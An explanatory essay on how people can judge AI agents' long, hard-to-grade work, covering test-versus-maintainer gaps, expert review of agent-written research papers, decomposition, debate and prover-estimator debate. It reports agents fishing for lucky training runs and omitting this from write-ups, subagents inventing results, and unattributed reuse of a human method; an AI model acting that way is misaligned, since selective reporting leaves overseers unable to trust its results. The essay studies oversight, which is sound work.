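# Human evaluation of AI work without a known right answer: checking at scale and disagreement over criteria

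## When is there no right answer to check AI work against?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. They search for documents, write and run code, and draft text, often with no person involved until the end. Companies, governments and researchers now ask agents for work that skilled professionals used to do, such as a software feature, a literature review or a planning report. Someone then has to judge whether the work is good. In the simplest case, the reviewer can check it against ground truth, meaning a correct answer that someone established independently of the reviewer, but much professional work has no such answer.

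Longer tasks are harder to review. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a research nonprofit's web page tracking what AI agents can do, measures a task by how long a human expert needs to do it. Long-horizon work takes an agent many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or weeks. Because the steps must depend on one another, METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which a thousand people could share out, as a thousand-hour task. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. METR's own tasks have clear success criteria that a program can score, but METR cautions that most jobs do not. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that work that is hard to grade rarely makes it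 into benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI, so the long tasks in them are easier to grade than long tasks in general.

Without an answer sheet, reviewers rely on criteria. A criterion is a standard for judging an output, such as accuracy, clarity or fairness, and a rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points or weights. An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of an AI system, with or without a rubric. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats tests, rubrics and AI judges as stand-ins for what the user wanted. According to the paper, automatic tests of code take few resources to run but check only a small part of the user's intent. AI judges cover more of it, but a strong enough model can learn to exploit them. Expert human review is faithful to the user's intent and hard to fool, but there is not enough of it. Scalable oversight refers to methods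 that let people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided, usually with help from AI and often by splitting one hard judgement into several easier ones. How much these methods can do depends on why there is no known answer.

### Three situations behind one phrase

People say "there is no ground truth" about three situations that call for different remedies.

In some cases a right answer exists but takes a lot of work to establish. Mochen Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, imagines a model that has extracted one number from a particular table in each of a million PDF files. Each number is either right or wrong, and competent people would agree on which. But the only sure way to check a number is to open the file, find the table and read it, which means redoing the task. More staff or better tools would help.

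In other cases the answer exists, or will exist, but nobody can get it by the time a decision is due. Forecasts are the standard example. *Just "Prioritize Ridership"*, a post on public transport consultant Jarrett Walker's blog Human Transit, calls ridership "not very predictable" because pandemics and economic conditions affect it. A reviewer can find a bad method in a passenger forecast, but can't yet check the forecast against next year's passenger count. Sometimes the answer never becomes available. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can safely put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm to see whether it would. Researchers have to infer the answer from indirect tests.

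In the remaining situation, reviewers share no standard that would determine an answer. Two editors may agree on every fact in a biography and every weakness in its prose but still differ over whether to publish it, because one cares more about new material and the other about readability. This is criteria disagreement, a disagreement about which standards apply or how much each counts. It remains even when reviewers agree on the facts, and spending more money or waiting longer does not settle it.

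Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts the line between a missing answer and a missing standard into mathematical form. Let X be the input a model receives and Y the output it should produce. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain that output is before anyone looks at the input, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of the uncertainty the input removes. Their ratio is a ceiling on how reliable any model can be at the task:

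R = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

What lies between the ceiling and perfect reliability then splits in two:

1 − R = δᵣ + δᵤ

The term δᵣ is the share of uncertainty that could be removed by further information, such as a fuller specification, another medical test or a user's known preferences. The term δᵤ is the share that depends on the reader, the cultural moment or taste, and so has no fixed value to look up. Both terms are zero for a formal proof. In medical diagnosis, δᵣ is positive and δᵤ is zero. In creative writing and open-ended advice, δᵤ is positive, and a larger model or longer prompt will not remove it.

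Majumdar supports this by comparing benchmark scores. On the mathematics benchmarks where the leading models' scores had bunched together, they were near the maximum, but on most of the writing benchmarks they had bunched together well below it. This fits a permanent gap, although inconsistent grading might produce the same plateau. To apply the formula, somebody still has to decide whether a given preference is a fact not yet collected or a matter with no fixed value, which is often what people disagree about. The formula also leaves out the effort of checking, so Yang's million PDF files count as fully verifiable however many years checking them would take.

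### Why checking is often cheaper than producing

A common hope about AI work is that people can check it even if they cannot do it as fast as an agent. This depends on checking taking less effort than doing the work. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" for the fact that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Sudoku is an example because the effort goes into searching through many possible entries and testing them against constraints that interact. The checker skips that search and only needs to confirm that each row, column and box of the completed grid holds the digits one to nine.

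Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when producing it takes little search. Wei's example is the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as much work to check as to calculate. The same can be true of other people's data-processing code. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes even more focused effort than writing it. Before judging the script, the reviewer must reconstruct the logic that the author worked out while writing. According to the Qwen Team, checking is now generally harder than producing code for coding agents, since models can easily write complicated programs.

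Checking work can also take far more effort than producing it. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. The effort depends heavily on what the reviewer has to certify. One lookup may be enough to show that a sentence is false once someone has flagged it, but to certify that a long report contains no false sentences, the reviewer has to check them all.

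Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, checking a competition mathematics problem is trivial, and with a thorough set of tests, a reviewer can assess a program without reading it. Wei also gives an example where preparation helps only partly. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would settle many answers but not all. The benefit of having a second AI system do the checking is less certain. Yang objects that when verifying an answer is nearly as hard as producing it, it is unclear how much credibility the verifying model adds.

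All of this depends on the people who write the answer key or the tests knowing what belongs in them. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on. Four concern the checking, which should be fast, work on many solutions at once, track quality closely, and allow solutions to be ranked. The other is that "everyone agrees what good solutions are". Engineering can improve the checking, but it does not make people agree on what a good solution is.

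### Crisp or fuzzy, easy or hard to supervise

Researchers often sort tasks by whether they have clear evaluation criteria. Bowkis and colleagues separate this from whether people judge the tasks well, which is easily confused with it. They call tasks with clear criteria crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, so it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. They treat the difference between crisp and fuzzy as a spectrum. They also call a task hard to supervise when people's judgements of whether an output is correct are systematically flawed, and easy to supervise when people judge it reliably, even if they cannot explain how.

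Bowkis and colleagues use the easy/hard distinction to divide up fuzzy tasks, but it applies equally well to crisp ones, which gives four combinations.

| | Easy to supervise | Hard to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisp** | A completed sudoku. The rules are explicit and a reader can apply them in a minute or two. | A long proof with a well-hidden false step. Mathematicians agree on what a valid proof is, but readers find this one convincing. |
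| **Fuzzy** | Whether a picture contains a bus. Few people could write an exact definition, but nearly everyone can tell. | What a body of research implies. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travels through an "aether", and they were wrong. |

The proof example is realistic, since Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models make. It also shows that a task can change column without changing row. If the author rewrites the proof in Lean, a language whose software checks each step, the standard of validity stays the same but the reviewer's weakness matters less. The aether took longer to correct, as physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity eighteen years later. Bowkis and colleagues worry that undetected errors could pile up in AI-run safety research,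 where waiting that long for a correction would be too risky.

The picture of the bus shows that the two parts of the definition of fuzziness, criteria that are hard to state and experts who may disagree, can occur separately. People can agree almost perfectly without being able to state their criterion, or disagree completely even when they state their criteria precisely. *Benchmarking Real Work* uses the term more broadly, for any task that is hard to evaluate, whether because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily check that a clear goal was met. The narrower definition is more useful for separating disagreement over criteria from difficulty in checking.

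"Hard to supervise" has a limit too, because the label does not fit when two reviewers weigh the same criteria differently and no further fact would decide between them. Calling a judgement flawed assumes there was something to get right, as there was with the aether, but in this case neither reviewer is necessarily making a mistake.

### An invented example: the bus report

In a hypothetical case, a city asks an AI agent to compare two bus networks that would cost the same to run. Plan A would carry more passengers, while Plan B would serve more neighbourhoods. The agent works through timetables, census tables and budgets, then delivers a report with 400 factual claims, 60 analytical decisions and one recommendation about which plan to choose.

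The report is made up, but the dilemma is familiar in transport planning. Human Transit's *Basics*, another of Walker's posts, describes a fictional town with 18 buses. If the planner puts them all on the busiest streets, waits are short and ridership is high, but some places have no service. If the planner spreads them over every street, everyone lives near a stop, but buses come so rarely that few people use them. On a fixed budget, a planner who wants more ridership has to accept less coverage, and vice versa.

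Most of the 400 factual claims can be checked against records, such as how often a route runs, how many people live in a district and what a driver costs per hour. The difficulty is time, since checking all 400 at six minutes each would take 40 hours. A few of the claims are forecasts of passenger numbers, which can't be checked until the network is running. The city will build only one of the two planned networks, so the forecasts for the other can never be checked.

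Some of the 60 analytical decisions have a right answer, and others do not. If the agent counted a passenger who changes buses as two people and reported the total as the number of people served, any transport planner would call that an error. But an analyst could defend either including or excluding a pandemic year from the data. Some decisions that look technical also involve a judgement about people. Suppose the agent counts a household as served if it lies within 800 metres of a stop. A reviewer thinking of residents who have difficulty walking might insist on 400 metres, which would reduce the number of neighbourhoods that Plan A "serves".

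Real documents show a similar mixture. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes by three AI scribes, systems that write up a consultation from its transcript. A verification panel confirmed 37 of 115 suspected wrong doses or measurements (32.2%) and 97 of 395 suspected fabricated facts (24.6%), but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A checker can compare a dose with the transcript, but confirming an omission requires a judgment about what the note should have contained. Part of the gap may arise because the suspected omissions were weaker candidates to begin with, so the figures do not measure disagreement directly. They do suggest that a checking process can look thorough while mostly catching the errors that are easiest to settle.

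The agent's recommendation still has to be checked. Walker's post lists the benefits of each kind of network. One reduces driving and needs a lower subsidy per rider, while the other gives access to people who cannot drive and some service to every district. Walker is blunt about how to balance them: "There is no technical answer. Your answer will depend on your values." A council member could accept all 400 claims and all 60 decisions and still reject the agent's recommendation without misunderstanding anything.

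Reviewers can still check whether the recommendation follows from the priorities the report states, whether an error among the claims would reverse it, and whether the city has already decided what it wants. According to Streetsblog's *Jarrett Walker Empty Buses Serve a Purpose* (2013), Reno chose to devote 80% of its service to ridership and 20% to coverage, while Walker, who makes a point of never recommending the numbers, left that choice to the community. Whether a plan complies with a policy like Reno's is largely a question of fact. If a city has no such policy, an agent that recommends Plan A is also making a choice about priorities that the city has not yet made.

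## What do automatic tests miss in long AI projects?

An automatic test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks that it does what the person who wrote the test expected. It cannot catch a fault that person did not foresee, and some qualities are hard to test automatically. Documentation, for example, is mostly free-form prose, so it is hard to write a test for its quality (METR, 2025). How much tests miss is easiest to measure in open-source software, where experienced people already decide which changes to accept.

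### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR compared test results with human decisions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if an AI agent's change to the project's code passes a set of tests. In the projects themselves, a change also has to satisfy a maintainer, who decides what goes into the main code. METR recruited four maintainers from three projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing which changes came from AI. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason for any refusal.

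For the main comparison, METR sent the maintainers only changes that had passed the tests and counted the rest as rejected. That would be unfair to the agents if the tests often failed good work. In a small separate check of 27 problems, METR found only one where the tests had failed a valid solution.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so a rejection does not prove that a change is bad. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would get a corrected score of 50%. On average, the automatic scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it (standard error 2.7). Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly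 half of the changes that passed the tests.

The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to refuse a good AI change without good reason as a good human one. This is hard to verify because the human changes were finished work that a project had already accepted, and a maintainer may have recognised some of them. The 68% figure also doesn't distinguish careless refusals from differences in standards between the current maintainer and whoever accepted the code years ago. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so around half of their refusals concerned work they considered nearly done. METR therefore tried a more lenient rule, passing any change that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way there. The agents' scores were still roughly half of the automatic ones, so refusals of nearly finished work do not explain the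 gap.

The maintainers rejected changes that did not fix the problem, broke other code, or had poor code quality, such as being verbose or not following the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without properly solving the problem. They accepted few more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on quality, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. The pattern is loose and covers only five models, but it suggests that as agents get better at passing tests, more of their remaining problems concern code quality.

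METR cautions that each agent had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas a human developer would normally respond to a maintainer's comments. It also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality complaints. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but only one pytest maintainer took part, so we can't tell whether the project or the person is strict. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

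These jobs were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, so the gap may be larger or smaller in work that lasts for days.

### Six days on an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a research paper that is not yet public. The researchers who wrote the paper then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

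The two papers in the experiment were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, computing time for experiments and access to the open web. The reviewers rejected both resulting papers.

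| Reviewers' score | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated parts of its work, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to make their results look better.

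What went wrong was mostly research judgement. From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
- They responded to criticism without imagination, usually by adding caveats or claiming less when the experiment needed a new design.
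- They did not abandon a failing approach and start again. When its early detectors failed, the tables agent argued that no such detector could exist and wrote that up instead.
- They managed their resources poorly. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, despite drafts that their own AI reviewer was still rejecting.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran past the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

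A simple program could have caught the last of these faults by counting pages. The others are harder to detect automatically, although the agents had AI reviewers to consult. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. But it listed the fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which used the same tool, concludes that it "cannot be trusted in isolation". Because both of the agents' papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers recognise good research or simply reject everything.

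Two cases show that a well-funded agent can carry out every step of a project and still produce work that specialists reject, but they don't show how often this happens. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own software, and saw most of the same failures. Unlike the earlier agents, this one spent its whole model budget in just over two days, and it found a real dataset where they had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. The repeat makes it less likely that a defect in one model or one piece of software explains the failures, but it adds no new research question. The agents might also have done better on less ambitious questions.

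There are good reasons to doubt that the reviewers were neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already chosen a different way to answer the same question. They also co-authored the evaluation, and a member of its design team had co-written the original tables paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge much of this, and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

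Anonymous conference review can be inconsistent, however. When NeurIPS ran two committees on the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. Readers can also check some of the objections in the shadow evaluation themselves. For example, Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, complained that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. Anyone who reads the paper can see that this does not follow. The judgement that a result is "of limited interest" depends much more on who is judging.

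In METR's study, the same reviewers also judged human work, without knowing who had produced it. This study lacked that safeguard, and its reviewers might well have been harsh on a rival human team too. The scores would be more informative if other specialists read the agent's paper and the original side by side without knowing which was which.

### Tasks that never reach a benchmark

Both studies depended on scarce experts, an expense that most benchmarks avoid by using tasks that a program can grade. The LessWrong essay mentioned earlier calls the resulting shortage of hard-to-grade tasks a sampling bias and argues that it makes agents look more capable than they are. In the tasks that benchmarks do include, an agent can often tell whether it is making progress. These tasks also suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, so benchmarks tend to contain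 the kind of work that models have practised most.

The essay offers little direct evidence beyond an impression that models do worse when people grade them. METR's maintainer study does not supply the missing evidence, because it changed the grader but kept the tasks the same. It shows that automatic grading is too generous on tasks already in a benchmark, and the sampling bias would add to that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of AI capability sped up from 2024, but it adds a caveat consistent with the essay, that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

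The essay proposes drawing test tasks from work that engineers are already doing. Before starting, an engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down roughly what they intend to do. After finishing, they use an AI system to turn those notes into full instructions and a list of grading conditions, and they check both. An agent then attempts the task from the saved copy, and either an AI judge or the engineer grades the result. An engineer who has just done the job knows where the difficulties are, so they should, according to the essay, be able to say whether the agent's version could replace their own in less than 5% of the time the task took (under two hours for a 40-hour task).

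That 5% is a guess, and nobody has yet reported measuring it. The proposal also shares a weakness with the shadow evaluations, because graders who have just settled on one solution may mark down an equally good alternative. Asking them whether the agent's work could replace their own makes this more likely. The essay concedes that strategy documents and exploratory research would still be hard to grade, and suggests testing those skills as part of larger projects with clearer goals.

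Some organisations already test agents on their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and applied the standards expected of a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the rubric points on average. This does not mean that 65% of the work was ready to use.

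OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise can't be attributed to better models alone. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. That code is not obviously harder to grade than monitoring, so tasks can be hard for agents even when the criteria for success are clear.

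The figures come with less information about quality. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still complained in interviews about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". In its coverage of an earlier OpenAI report, The Rundown AI noted that the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. This can reintroduce the sampling bias, because the missing tasks are probably the hardest to judge. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

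### A good score with a misleading write-up

People still need to read an AI's work even when the project has a clear numerical target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a new method for further training a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, with no internet access. It then compared their results with those of a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen.

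On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower and included improvements outside the task. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported better results than this. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and benefited from the lucky ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the typical run, even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its own.

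The write-ups also described the agents' methods at length without making clear that the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they built on. Owen and Bye point out that this was not directly untrue. A reader who checked each sentence separately might have found nothing wrong, because the problem was what the agents had left out. The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, had given up their more exciting claims. The evidence is too limited to tell whether the models, the instructions or the numerical target explain the difference.

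Newer models were also harder to assess. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without attribution, and it had probably encountered that method in training. The score measured how well the method worked, so only someone who knew the literature could see that it was not new.

### Errors of fact and failures to meet a standard

The faults in these studies call for different responses. Some are errors of fact or reasoning that competent reviewers would accept as errors once someone pointed them out. Others are failures to meet a standard, and a reviewer has to decide how high that standard should be.

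| | Errors of fact | Failures to meet a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes (METR) | The change does not fix the problem, or it breaks other code. | The code is verbose or in a poor style. |
| Research papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | The agent draws a general conclusion from a few failed attempts. The paper is over the page limit. | The data are too narrow, the prose is too dense, or the result is of little interest. |
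| Training methods (Owen and Bye) | A gain comes from repeated runs. An existing method appears as a new one. | The improvement is too small to count as a useful innovation. |

Whether a question is one of fact or judgment depends partly on what people have written down. If a software project has a published style guide, whether a change follows it is a question of fact, as compliance with Reno's bus policy was. A maintainer who finds the code ugly is making a judgment. METR's "code quality" category includes both, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the 24-point gap came from differing standards. Deciding whether a dataset is large enough also involves both. A statistician can calculate how large an effect must be for the dataset to reveal it, but somebody has to decide how large an effect matters.

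Fixing factual errors may not make the work acceptable. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on an assessment of 135 AI-generated papers. The researchers found integrity defects in 114, but none of the 135 met all the criteria that scientists had set, so the other 21 also failed at least one criterion.

In the bus example, a program could confirm that all the figures in the agent's report match their sources and that the totals add up. It would still pass a report that counted passengers twice when they changed buses, as long as the arithmetic was consistent. A transport planner who noticed this error could write a test for it, and no colleague would object. The program would also accept the report's 800-metre rule for which households count as served. A planner could write a test for 400 metres instead, but planners disagree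 about the distance, so the test would only enforce one side's view.

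## Can a long piece of work be checked part by part?

When a report is too long for anyone to judge as a whole, a reviewer can try decomposition, which means splitting the work into parts, judging each part separately, and combining the verdicts into a verdict on the whole. For the bus report, a reviewer might first divide the recommendation into claims about cost, passenger numbers and coverage, and then divide the cost claim into wages, fuel and maintenance. The reviewer keeps dividing until one person can answer each question quickly, such as whether the wage figure matches the city's payroll. If the wage, fuel and maintenance figures are right and nothing is missing from the list, the reviewer can accept the total cost.

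The split may leave something out, the reviewer may misjudge a part, or the rule for combining the verdicts may be bad. Researchers have studied AI-assisted decomposition since 2018, mainly to train models on tasks that people cannot grade directly, but the same methods could help someone review finished work.

### Amplification, staged summaries and debate

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by putting subquestions to copies of an AI model and combining the answers. The model then trains to predict the combined answer. At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and the model learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can answer those easy questions, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which the model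 learns next. If the cycle keeps working, the model ends up approximating a very large team of people, without needing known right answers to train on.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. They split the comparison into usefulness, cost and possible risks, and then split usefulness into the needs of particular groups of riders, likely usage, and delays. They did not test this example. Their experiments used five small computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, and a ready-made program split up each puzzle. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but Christiano and colleagues say this is not evidence about whether people can split up real tasks.

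In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried decomposition on books, mostly novels, using feedback from people. A program cut each book into about 200 passages on average, and a model summarised each passage. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two. They only had to read the short text that the model was summarising at that stage. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

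For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events. The models were early ones from the GPT-3 family, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. Their mistakes are more informative, because some came from splitting the books into parts.

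Debate breaks down only the part of the work that is in dispute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a version in *AI safety via debate* in which two AI systems defend their answers in front of a human judge. In their example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The system recommending Alaska argues that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument, chosen by opponents that each try to expose the other's weakest point. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

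Debate can quickly narrow a very large dispute. Suppose one system reports the result of a million-step calculation, and its opponent says it is wrong. The first system states the intermediate result at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this process on that half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, in which the amount a judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the calculation.

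The same narrowing can work in ordinary language. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate over a large change to a program. The critic says one function returns a wrong value, and the argument narrows to how a software library behaves, then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

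There is less experimental evidence than theory. In the original test, Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge, and the debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges answered questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the p-value for that comparison was 1.0, which is no evidence of an effect.

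Debate may also work less well on stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

### How small errors add up

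Even very reliable checks of each part can leave a lot of doubt about the whole. Suppose each of the 60 analytical decisions in the bus report has a 99% chance of being sound after checking, and that faults occur independently. The chance that all 60 are sound is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. To raise that to 95%, each decision would need about a 99.9% chance of being sound.

Faults are rarely independent, and this can greatly change the chance that the whole work is sound. If the only possible fault is a bad spreadsheet that would spoil every decision at once, the chance that all 60 decisions are sound is 99%. If faults never occur together, the chance of a fault somewhere is 60 × 1%, or 60%, so the chance that all the decisions are sound is only 40%. A reviewer who knows only that each decision is 99% reliable can't tell which case applies.

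Errors also build up when later parts use earlier ones. Wu and colleagues found that people rated summaries of whole books lower than summaries at any individual stage. At each stage, raters compared a summary only with the text the model had received. If an early summary wrongly reported that a character had died, a later summary that repeated the mistake would count as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let raters consult the original book, but this would have complicated the task, and their models could not take in enough text at once.

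Some conclusions can survive several faulty parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if a majority of published papers correctly support it. If two-thirds of the papers appear to support it, at least a quarter of those supporting papers, or a sixth of all the papers, must be wrong before the majority disappears. But if only 50 of 99 papers appear to support it, one faulty supporting paper is enough to remove the majority.

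Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number, ρ, to express how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its parts. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

This holds however the errors cluster. When the conclusion needs every part to be right, ρ equals the number of parts. For the 60 decisions, the limit is 60 × 0.01 = 0.6, which matches the 40% case above. For a two-thirds majority, ρ is 4, so the same 1% error rate gives the conclusion at most a 4% chance of being wrong. For 50 papers out of 99, ρ is 50.

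A reviewer of the bus report could therefore start by asking how many of the agent's decisions would have to change before Plan A lost its lead in passengers. If Plan A would keep its lead despite errors in any ten of them, 99% reliability is ample. If one wrong decision could erase the lead, the reviewer needs to find every decision that could do this and check those much more carefully.

### When nobody can find the false step

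Debate works only if an honest debater can find the mistake in the other side's argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a problem from debates between people, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could make a long argument for a false conclusion without either side knowing which step was wrong. The honest debater could tell that the conclusion was false but couldn't show the judge where the argument failed.

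Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime, but there is no known quick way to find its factors, and some encryption systems depend on this difficulty. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test and learn that at least one of these statements is false, but to identify a false one, the honest debater would have to find a factor. If the honest debater guesses, the judge will probably check a true statement. The judge can't simply reject any argument that the opponent says has a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say that about a correct argument too.

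One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computation. But according to the 2025 paper, the debaters have to set out every step in a form that a person could judge. A programmer would have to document how and why each piece of the code works, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

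The 2025 paper instead proposes prover-estimator debate. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true but does not have to find the mistake. The prover then picks a part whose estimate it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. The debate continues on that part until it reaches a question a human can judge. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimate turns out to be in the direction it named.

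Suppose one of 100 parts is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator can give each part a 1% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point. The prover therefore earns almost nothing by hiding a mistake it can't locate itself.

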